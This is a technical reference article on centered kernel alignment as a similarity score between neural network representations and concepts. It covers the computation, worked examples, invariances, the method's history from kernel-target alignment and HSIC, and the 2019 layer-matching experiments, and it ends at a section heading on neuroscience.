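# Centered kernel alignment as a similarity score between neural representations and interpretable concepts

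## What the score compares and how it is computed

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly two sets of numbers arrange the same inputs. Researchers use it mainly to study neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a week of electricity readings, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of intermediate numbers called hidden activations. These numbers result from training rather than design, so nobody knows in advance what they represent. One way to investigate is to collect the activations for a few hundred inputs, record the values of something people understand, such as a class label, for the same inputs, and use CKA to measure how far inputs that are alike in the first set are also alike in the second.

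*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) defined the score in its present form for kernel methods, a family of learning algorithms that work from similarities between pairs of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) then applied it to the layers of neural networks. The calculation is the same whether a layer is compared with another layer or with a concept.

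### Representations and concept targets

Suppose a network processes $n$ inputs, and one part of it, such as a whole layer, has $p_1$ units that each produce one activation per input. The representation is the $n \times p_1$ matrix $X$ of these activations, with one row per input and one column per unit.

The concept target $Y$ is a matrix built the same way, with one row per input, except that its columns hold the values of a concept. A yes/no label takes one column, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The hour of the day at which a meter took a reading also fits in one column. The target can also be the output of another model, if that model is simple enough to follow. *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) used both the hour and a simple model as targets for parts of Autoformer, a neural network that forecasts long time series. The simple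 model was autoregressive, which means it predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values, so a person can see from the weights how much each past value counted.

$X$ and $Y$ must have the same inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of columns, and no unit has to correspond to a particular column of the concept. This is possible because CKA measures how similar every two inputs are within $X$, does the same within $Y$, and compares the two tables of similarities. Kornblith and colleagues took this approach from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, and even species, whose neurons they cannot match one to one.

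The score therefore depends on how the concept is encoded. If the hour is a single number from 0 to 23, 23:00 and midnight are at opposite ends of the scale, although they are an hour apart. Two columns that give the position of the hour hand on a 24-hour clock face place them next to each other. Both are encodings of the hour of the day, but the same neural representation will generally get a different score against each.

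### The computation

The first step is to build the two similarity matrices (also called kernel matrices). In linear CKA, the default meaning of CKA here, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their rows:

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad L = YY^{\top}.$$

Both matrices are $n \times n$, whatever the widths of $X$ and $Y$. For a yes/no label, $L$ has a 1 where two inputs share a label and a −1 where their labels differ.

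The second step is centering. Let $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Multiplying by $H$ on both sides gives the centered matrices

$$\tilde K = HKH, \qquad \tilde L = HLH.$$

This centering takes each entry $K_{ij}$, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. Subtracting the mean of each column of $X$ from that column before computing $K$ has the same effect.

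Centering can change the score greatly. Suppose four inputs have labels (1, 1, −1, −1) and a single unit has activations (11, 11, 9, 9) on them. The unit tracks the label perfectly, but the raw dot products between inputs are 121, 99 and 81. Because these are all large and positive, every input looks similar to every other, and the uncentered score is about 0.01. Subtracting the mean of 10 turns the activations into (1, 1, −1, −1), which are identical to the labels, and the score becomes 1.

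The third step multiplies the two centered matrices entry by entry and adds everything up. Up to a constant factor, the sum is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and here it equals the sum of entrywise products. HSIC is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one matrix tend to be similar in the other. But it also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation quadruples HSIC, even though the arrangement of the inputs stays the same.

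The last step removes this dependence on scale. Write $h_{KL}$ for the HSIC of the two matrices, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ for the HSIC of each matrix with itself. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}}.$$

The factor $1/(n-1)^2$ cancels, so some definitions leave it out, including the one in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). There are several ways to estimate HSIC from a sample, and Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that the choice can change the final score a great deal. The formula above is the ordinary estimate, which tends to be too high when there are few inputs. A later section compares it with the debiased estimate.

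A common alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a small bandwidth emphasizes local, nonlinear structure, whereas linear CKA compares global geometry. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and kept to the linear one.

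### The linear form

For linear CKA there is a shorter route that never builds an $n \times n$ matrix. If $X$ and $Y$ already have centered columns, then

$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}) = \|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The left side compares similarities between inputs. The right side adds up the squared dot products between every unit and every column of the concept. These are the same number, and so

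$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

With 10,000 inputs and 64 units, $X^{\top}X$ has 4,096 entries against the hundred million of $K$.

In the simplest case, one unit and one concept column, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two. With more units it becomes a weighted affair. A representation has principal components, directions ranked by how much of the variance lies along them. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance along the $i$-th component and $r_i$ for the correlation between that component and a one-column concept. Then the general expression that Kornblith and colleagues derive becomes

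$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i r_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

Linear CKA weights each principal component in proportion to its variance. An appendix to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) similarly describes it as a comparison of all pairs of principal components, weighted by the variance each explains. A concept that lies along a low-variance direction therefore adds little to the score, even if that direction tracks the concept perfectly.

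### An example by hand

Take four inputs and the concept $y = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. The representation has two units. The first reproduces $y$, and the second carries an unrelated property $z = (1, -1, 1, -1)$. All columns have mean zero, so centering changes nothing. The similarity matrices are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0\\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

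Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 16. The squared entries of $K$ add up to 32 and those of $L$ to 16, so the score is

$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{32}\cdot\sqrt{16}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71.$$

The linear form gives the same score. Here $X^{\top}y = (4, 0)$ has squared norm 16, $X^{\top}X$ is 4 times the identity and has norm $\sqrt{32}$, and $y^{\top}y = 4$.

The concept $y$ is still perfectly decodable from this representation, meaning that a simple trained predictor can recover it from the activations without error. Here, a linear predictor can do so by using the first unit and ignoring the second. The score is below 1 because of the second unit. Inputs 1 and 2 share a label, so their similarity in $L$ is the highest in that matrix, but they differ in $z$, so their similarity in $K$ is 0.

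More unrelated units would lower the score further. With $k$ uncorrelated columns of equal variance, of which one is $y$, it is $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a hundred columns bring it down to 0.1 with $y$ still there to be read. (If the variances are unequal the score can move either way, as the next section works out.)

### What 0, 1 and the values between mean

Cortes and colleagues prove that CKA lies between 0 and 1. CKA is the cosine of the angle between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, with each matrix flattened into a vector, so it cannot exceed 1 by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. It cannot be negative because its numerator equals a squared norm, which is $\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2$ in the linear case.

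The score is exactly 1 when the two centered similarity matrices are equal up to a positive factor. For a yes/no concept, this requires all inputs with the same label to have identical activations, so the representation can encode only the label. Most useful layers also encode other information and therefore score below 1.

A score of exactly 0 means that every unit has zero correlation with every column of the concept on these inputs, so a linear predictor fitted to them does no better than guessing the average. The activations can still encode the concept nonlinearly. For example, suppose a single unit has activations (2, −2, 1, −1) for the same $y$ as before. The dot product is 2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the score is 0, but the absolute value of the activation completely determines the label. An HSIC of 0 rules out every kind of dependence only with certain richer kernels, called universal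 kernels, and the dot product is not one of them.

The score is also undefined when all inputs in the sample have the same label, because centering turns $L$ into zeros and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Some implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as does the definition in *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from tables. The result is then 0 instead of an error, and a careless reader could mistake it for a finding.

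A score of 0.71 means only that the two centered similarity matrices are at an angle of about 45 degrees. It does not mean that the representation captures 71% of the concept, or captures it for 71% of the inputs. In the example above, the score is 0.71 even though the label can be read for all four inputs. A single unit that outputs 1 or −1 can get the same score while agreeing with the label on 92% of inputs. If there are 100 inputs, 50 with each label, and the unit gets four of each group wrong, its correlation with the label is 0.84, and the square of that is 0.71. If the unit agreed with the label on 70% of the inputs, with its errors split evenly, it would score only 0.16.

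### What leaves the score unchanged

Linear CKA does not change when a representation is shifted, scaled or rotated. Centering removes any constant added to a unit across all inputs, and the normalisation cancels any nonzero number that multiplies the whole representation. Rotating the representation by an orthogonal matrix $U$ leaves $K$ unchanged because $(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. The score is therefore the same whether a concept is encoded in one unit or along a diagonal across fifty. Reordering the units is also an orthogonal transformation, so their order does not affect the score.

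Stretching a single direction, however, does change the score, because it changes the variances that serve as weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues give an extreme example for a related method of comparing similarities. One system encodes a signal A in 99% of its neurons and a signal B in 1%, and a second system does the reverse. Both contain the same information, so regression from one to the other would treat them as identical, but a comparison of similarities finds them very different. With 100 neurons per system and two uncorrelated signals of equal variance, the linear CKA score is 198/9802, or about 0.02.

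Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity for two reasons. First, they prove that an index that ignores every invertible linear transformation, including stretching, must give the same value to all full-rank representations with at least as many units as there are inputs, so it is useless for wide layers. Second, they argue that scale carries information, since networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components.

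Those reasons are good for comparing two networks but weaker for testing whether a concept is present. Researchers often run that test with a probe, a small predictor trained on frozen activations to see whether the concept can be decoded from them. A probe can undo a stretch by adjusting its weights, and an ordinary linear regression of the concept on the representation fits equally well before and after the stretch. CKA has no such weights to adjust, so it instead measures how much of the overall arrangement of the inputs follows the concept.

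### Checking a printed formula

Some papers misprint the formula, so anyone copying it should test it first. The quickest test is to compare a representation with itself, which must give 1. An appendix to Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu's *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) wrongly squares both norms in the denominator. Setting $Y = X$ then gives $1/\|X^{\top}X\|_F^2$, which is 1/32 for the two-unit representation above. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) gives a distance, 1 minus the score, but omits the square in the numerator, so the distance from that same representation to itself is about 0.82 instead of 0. These errors may not have affected the experiments, since published code often differs from the printed formula.

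*Training the Untrainable* (Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct formula for CKA but describes its scale backwards, with 0 for identical representations and 1 for very different ones. The paper minimises 1 minus CKA to make two networks more alike, which makes sense only if a higher CKA means greater similarity.

Comparing $X$ with itself still gives 1 if the calculation omits centering or takes the square root of the whole score, so this test misses both errors. If adding 10 to every activation changes the score, the centering is missing. The four-input example catches the extra square root, since the correct formula gives 0.71 and the version with the square root gives 0.84.

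## 2001 to 2012: a score for how well a kernel fits a label

Kernel alignment began as a comparison between a kernel and a label, and the guarantees that researchers proved in its first decade are about that case. Scoring a representation against a concept is therefore close to the original use, and comparing network layers came later.

### Choosing a kernel before training

A kernel method, such as the support vector machine, learns about its inputs only through the similarities its kernel assigns to pairs of them, so a badly chosen kernel gives poor results. Training a classifier with every candidate kernel and comparing the errors can identify a good one, but this is slow. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues (2001) proposed a score for kernels that can be computed from labelled examples without training a classifier.

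Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1. If we already knew it for every input, the ideal kernel would give two inputs a similarity of 1 when their labels match and −1 when they differ. On $n$ inputs that ideal is the matrix $yy^{\top}$, and the alignment of a real kernel matrix $K$ is its cosine with the ideal:

$$A = \frac{\langle K, yy^{\top}\rangle_F}{n\,\|K\|_F},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. This is the formula for CKA without the centering step.

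Cristianini and colleagues offered two results in its support. The alignment on a random sample is close to its expected value, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a kernel that fits the label on one sample should fit it on the next. And high alignment implies that a very simple classifier works. This classifier, the Parzen window, takes the average of the known labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the new input, and outputs its sign. The paper puts its error at no more than about $1 - A$, plus terms that shrink with more data. (The proof has a hole in it, which Cortes and colleagues later repaired.)

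The experiments also reweighted the eigenvectors of a linear kernel on a breast cancer dataset to raise its alignment on the labelled part of the data, then measured alignment on the rest. With 80% of the data labelled, alignment on the held-out part rose from 0.092 to 0.219. With only 20% labelled, it fell from 0.081 to 0.034, even though alignment on the labelled part rose from 0.072 to 0.273. These results showed as early as 2001 that raising the score on one set of inputs could lower it on another.

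### HSIC as a test of dependence

Four years later, in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) approached a similar quantity from statistics. They wanted to know whether two variables are related in any way.

*Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance* (2010) explains HSIC using the fact that two variables $X$ and $Y$ are independent exactly when $f(X)$ and $g(Y)$ have zero covariance for every pair of bounded continuous functions $f$ and $g$. Nobody can check every pair, but each kernel has its own family of functions, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances over those families. How much an HSIC of zero proves about independence therefore depends on how rich the families are.

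With a dot-product kernel, HSIC tests only for linear relationships because the kernel supplies only linear functions, as *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes. An HSIC of zero then implies independence only if the variables are jointly Gaussian. With a *characteristic* kernel, one rich enough to distinguish any two probability distributions, an HSIC of zero implies independence for any distribution. The Gaussian (RBF) and Laplace kernels are characteristic, and so are the universal kernels of the previous section, at least on compact domains. Gretton (2015) showed in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that it is enough for the kernel on each variable to be characteristic separately. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) extends this result to essentially any space on which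 one can define probabilities.

These results concern the true HSIC of the whole population, and a value computed from a sample behaves differently. The unit from the previous section has activations (2, −2, 1, −1) and labels (1, 1, −1, −1). The absolute value of its activation determines the label, but its linear score is 0. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, its CKA score is 0.28. This score alone is not evidence of a relationship, because the other two ways of splitting the four inputs into pairs score 0.21 and 0.94. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, every labelling that uses both labels gets a positive score. A test therefore has to check whether the observed score is larger than chance would produce, for example by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the score.

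The set of features with the larger HSIC is not always the better one. *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* (2024) gives counterexamples to selecting input features by maximising HSIC, both for characteristic kernels and for the dot product.

### Why unbalanced labels require centering

By 2005, neither alignment nor HSIC had both normalisation and centering. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh combined alignment's normalisation with HSIC's centering, first in the conference paper *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms* and then in the longer article of 2012. They were trying to learn a kernel as a weighted sum of simpler ones, a problem on which earlier methods had not consistently beaten equal weights. One of their algorithms weights each simple kernel in proportion to its alignment with the label, and a more accurate one chooses all the weights jointly.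 Both need a score that rises with accuracy.

The uncentered score does not always do so. In the example that Cortes and colleagues give, a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs sit at the point (−1, 0) with label −1, and the rest sit at (1, 0) with label 1. The kernel is the dot product plus 1. No classification problem could be easier, whatever the value of $\alpha$, but the uncentered alignment is

$$A = \sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

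The uncentered score is 0.71 with equal numbers of each label and 0.91 with a 10/90 split. The kernel separates the labels equally well in both cases, so the increase comes only from the imbalance. The centered score is 1 for any mix that contains both labels.

Class imbalance can also give a useless kernel a high score. *Kernel Matrix Evaluation* (Nguyen and Ho, 2007) compares two kernels. The first maps each class to its own vector. The second maps half of each class to one vector and the other half to another, so it doesn't separate the classes at all. As the two vectors move closer together, the uncentered scores of both kernels approach the squared difference between the class proportions, which is 0.64 for a 10/90 split. After centering, the first kernel scores 1 and the second scores 0.

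Cortes and colleagues tested the effect of centering on real data by correlating the centered and uncentered alignment of various kernels with their accuracy on five datasets. On three of them (ionosphere, german and spambase), centering made little difference, and both versions had correlations above 0.93. On kinematics, centering raised the correlation from 0.86 to 0.96. On splice, a classification task, the uncentered score had a correlation of −0.45 with accuracy, so worse kernels tended to score higher, while the centered score had a correlation of 0.95. Centering takes very little computation, so a reversal on one dataset in five is enough reason to do it.

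### What a high score guarantees

The 2012 article also repaired the guarantee. The 2001 proof had assumed, in effect, that every input has the same average squared similarity to the others. Cortes and colleagues replace the assumption with a factor $\Gamma$, which is 1 in that case and grows when a few inputs have unusually large similarities. Write $\rho$ for the centered alignment between the kernel and the label over the whole population. Their predictor resembles the Parzen window:

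$$h^*(x) = \frac{\mathrm{E}_{x'}[\,y' K_c(x,x')\,]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[K_c^2]}},$$

the average label $y'$ of the other inputs, weighted by their centered similarity $K_c$ to $x$ and then rescaled. For a yes/no label, the sign of $h^*$ is wrong on at most a fraction $1 - \rho/\Gamma$ of inputs. For a numerical target with a mean square of 1, its mean squared error is at most $2(1-\rho)$.

Both bounds require the labels to have mean zero, a condition the article leaves out. In its own unbalanced example, with a 10/90 split, $\rho$ is 1 and the regression bound on the error is zero, but $h^*$ misses every label by 0.8, the mean of the labels. Subtracting the mean from the labels first restores the bound. For unbalanced classes, one can instead multiply $\rho$ in the classification bound by the variance of the labels, which is 0.36 here. Since $\Gamma$ is 3 in this example, the corrected bound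 allows an error of 88%, although the classifier makes no mistakes.

The theorem guarantees that a good predictor exists when the score is high. Once $\rho$ falls below 0.5, the regression bound exceeds 1, the error of always guessing the mean, so the theorem no longer guarantees a predictor better than that guess. It does not rule out a perfect predictor, even at $\rho = 0.1$.

Nguyen and Ho had made this point about the uncentered score in 2007, calling high alignment a sufficient but not a necessary condition for a good kernel. They tried four kernels on each of eight datasets. The Gaussian kernel had roughly the lowest error on seven of the eight, but the alignment score ranked it last on seven of the eight. This is partly because the score was not centered. All the entries of a Gaussian kernel are positive, and they prove that such a kernel cannot score above 0.71 uncentered when the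 classes are balanced. Their other objection also applies to the centered score. Inputs of the same class can differ in ways unrelated to the label. These differences lower the alignment whatever their direction, but they need not hurt a support vector machine.

A score computed from a sample can also differ from the population value $\rho$. Cortes and colleagues prove that the sample score approaches $\rho$ at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the constants in their bound are very large. Even in the most favourable case, with similarities scaled to at most 1, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about five million inputs. The theorem is therefore useful for establishing the rate but gives little help in judging a score from a few hundred inputs.

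### The score for a single concept

For one concept column it is possible to see exactly where the one-way behaviour comes from. Let $y$ be centered, and split the centered similarity matrix of the representation into its eigenvectors:

$$\tilde K = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^{\top}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per input, giving the positions of the inputs along the $i$-th principal component. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along it. The similarity matrix of the concept is $yy^{\top}$, so the numerator of CKA is

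$$\langle \tilde K, yy^{\top}\rangle_F = y^{\top}\tilde K y = \sum_i \lambda_i (u_i^{\top}y)^2.$$

Dividing the inner product of the two matrices by their norms, $\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$ and $\|y\|^2$, gives the variance-weighted formula from the previous section. The two match because $(u_i^{\top}y)^2/\|y\|^2$ is $r_i^2$, the squared correlation between component $i$ and the concept.

Now compare it with $R^2$, the share of the concept's variance that the best linear predictor explains on the same inputs. The components are uncorrelated with each other, so $R^2$ is just the sum of the $r_i^2$ over all components with nonzero variance. CKA is the same sum with each term multiplied by $\lambda_i/\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$, a weight that can never exceed 1. Hence

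$$\mathrm{CKA} \le R^2.$$

A score of 0.71 therefore does guarantee something: a linear predictor can explain at least 71% of the variance of the concept on these inputs. It may explain all of it. (For a layer with many units, a high $R^2$ on the same inputs proves little. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) shows that if the kernel matrix has enough rank, near-zero training error is nearly always achievable, whatever the target. Decodability needs a check on held-out inputs.)

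The weights also limit the maximum score. Even if the concept coincides with the strongest component, the score is only $\lambda_1/\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$, as Cristianini and colleagues observed in 2001, and it reaches 1 only if every other eigenvalue is zero. When one component dominates, CKA approaches the squared correlation between that component and the concept. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) derives the corresponding limit for two layers, in which the score depends only on their first components.

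A concept that is one of $r$ equally strong directions scores $1/\sqrt r$, as in the previous section, but a concept with several dimensions does better. Suppose it fills $k$ of the $r$ directions, also with equal strength. Then $\tilde K$ is $\lambda$ times a projection onto $r$ dimensions, $\tilde L$ is $\mu$ times a projection onto $k$ of them, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lambda\mu k}{\lambda\sqrt r\cdot\mu\sqrt k} = \sqrt{\frac kr}.$$

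A label with ten equally common classes, encoded as ten yes/no columns, has nine dimensions after centering. If it lies within a representation's 100 directions of equal variance, it scores 0.30, while a yes/no label scores 0.10, although a linear predictor can predict both without error. A researcher who compared these scores would conclude that the layer encodes the ten-class label three times as well, but the scores differ only because the labels have different numbers of dimensions.

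### Perfectly decodable, with a score near zero

In real layers some directions are much stronger than others, and the score then depends on which of them carries the concept. Return to the four inputs of the previous section, with $y = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and the unrelated property $z = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, and let the two units be $ay$ and $bz$. The eigenvalues are $4a^2$ and $4b^2$, and $y$ lies wholly along the first unit, so

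$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^4+b^4}}.$$

| $a$ (scale of the concept) | $b$ (scale of the unrelated property) | Share of variance along the concept | CKA | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 0.24 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |

In every row, dividing the first unit by $a$ recovers the label exactly. The score drops from 0.97 in the first row to 0.24 in the third only because the two properties swap scales. A score of 0.24 therefore doesn't mean that the representation barely encodes the label.

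The low score does still reflect something real, namely how many examples it takes to learn the concept. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive the error of kernel regression as the training set grows. On average, regression on $P$ examples recovers a fraction

$$\frac{P\eta}{P\eta+\kappa}$$

of the part of the target that lies along a component with eigenvalue $\eta$. Here $\kappa$ is a positive quantity that depends on the regularisation, the other eigenvalues and $P$ itself. Strong components come first, and weak ones need more examples. In one of their experiments, on images of handwritten digits, telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar in the two tasks, but more of the 0/1 label lay along the leading components.

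With enough examples, however, that fraction approaches 1 for every component whose eigenvalue is not zero, whereas the weight in CKA, $\lambda_i/\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$, settles at a fixed value as inputs are added. A heavily regularised probe trained on a few dozen inputs may well fail on a concept in a weak direction, and CKA will give that concept a low score for much the same reason. With more data the probe can learn the concept, but its CKA score will stay low.

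## 2019 to 2021: comparing the layers of neural networks

CKA can also compare two networks if a second network's representation replaces the concept target. Kornblith and colleagues used it this way in 2019 to ask whether networks trained from different random initial weights learn the same things. They could not compare the networks unit by unit, because unit 12 in one network need not have the same function as unit 12 in another, even if both networks have the same design. If the designs differ, the layers may not have the same number of units.

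Earlier work had mostly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The similarity of the layers is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. SVCCA, a variant from 2017, first discards the principal components with the least variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from 2018, keeps them all but gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of one layer's activity.

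### The trouble with ignoring linear maps

Plain CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map of either layer, and there is a good argument for wanting this. The next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the network's output unchanged, and the map $A$ seems to make no difference.

This is the kind of index that Kornblith and colleagues prove useless for wide layers, and the proof is short. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are two representations of the same $n$ inputs with $p$ units each, where $p$ is at least $n$, and both have rank $n$. Add $p-n$ rows to the bottom of $X$, chosen to fill the directions that its own rows miss, so that it becomes a square invertible matrix $X'$. Do the same to $Y$ to get $Y'$, and let $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $X'A = Y'$, and the top $n$ rows of this equation read $XA = Y$. An index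 $s$ that ignores invertible maps must therefore give

$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

for any third matrix $Z$. A trained layer and a table of random numbers would get the same score against any concept.

Layers this wide are common in image networks. The first layer of one network in the paper has 96 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 98,304 activations per image. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which has only 50,000 training images.

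Linear CKA avoids the problem because it ignores rotations but not stretches. The difference is easiest to see from the principal components. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the components of $X$ and $Y$, each a vector of length 1 over the inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be proportional to their variances. Squared CCA, linear regression of $X$ on $Y$, and CKA all add up the same squared cosines:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,$$

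$$R^2_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

where $p_1$ is the number of units in the narrower layer. CCA counts a direction with a millionth of the variance as heavily as the strongest one. Regression weights the directions of the layer it predicts, but not those of the layer it predicts from. CKA weights both. A linear probe is the regression case, with the concept as $X$ and the layer as $Y$.

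### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues compared these measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other copies. They counted a match as correct if the two layers had the same position in their networks.

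| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |

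The test left out the output layer, leaving nine candidates, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time. None of the CCA measures did much better, and changing the number of components that SVCCA keeps did not help. HSIC has the same numerator as CKA but no normalisation, so its accuracy of 22.2% shows how much the normalisation matters.

Width probably caused CCA's failure here, though the theorem about wide layers can't be the direct cause. This network is smaller than the one with 96 channels, and its widest layers have 16,384 activations per image, well below the 50,000 training images in the comparison. But a layer of 16,384 random, unrelated units would still account for about a third of any direction over 50,000 inputs by chance. The last layer before the output has 64 units, and Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks share only about ten directions there. If those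 ten matched perfectly and the rest not at all, the squared CCA score with the true counterpart would be 10/64, or 0.16, compared with 0.33 for the unrelated wide layer.

A second experiment fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders, the parts of translation models that read the source sentence. Each encoder has twelve sublayers of the same width. Every measure now did far better than chance, and linear CKA was often not the best. Across the four points in each sublayer where they recorded activations, linear CKA matched between 74% and 96% of sublayers correctly, and squared CCA between 88% and 95%. Linear CKA was ahead at only one of the four points.

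That one point does support the case for keeping scale. It comes just after a step that multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. These factors don't affect CCA, which matched 87.8% of sublayers both before and after the step. Linear CKA matched 78.6% before and 95.6% after, so the factors must hold information that helps identify the sublayers.

### What matching layers validates

A measure passes the test for a layer when it scores that layer's counterpart higher than the other layers. This is what's needed to line up two networks, and centered kernel alignment does it very well for small image networks. But only the ranking counts, so a measure that gave every counterpart 0.31 and every other layer 0.30 would pass 100% of the time.

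A correct match also doesn't show what the two layers have in common. Kornblith and colleagues computed the score separately within each class of images, so that the class label could not vary, and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those on all images. Much of the similarity between two networks must therefore come from something other than the class they learned to predict. Researchers can match layers without knowing what that something is, but they need to identify it when they test for a concept.

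The strong directions can also be enough to match two layers. Two networks agree mainly along their largest components, and Kornblith and colleagues found that these span far fewer dimensions than the layer has. The 99.3% success rate at matching layers is therefore no evidence that CKA would detect a concept in a weak direction.

In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of a network in which each layer was repeated eight times. More than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which might have meant that they added nothing, or that they added something small in variance but useful. CKA could not distinguish these possibilities, so the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on each layer to predict the class. Its accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

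Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, give a stronger reason for caution. They trained thousands of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three simple tasks, such as remembering the last value on each of three inputs. Although all the networks learned the tasks, both SVCCA and CKA grouped them by architecture and activation function. With SVCCA, a trained and an untrained network of the same type could be more similar than two trained networks of different types. This problem does not arise everywhere. In the image networks of Kornblith and colleagues, trained and untrained networks were much less similar than two trained ones. Where it does arise, a high score may reflect the networks' design more than what they learned.

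### The same comparison in neuroscience

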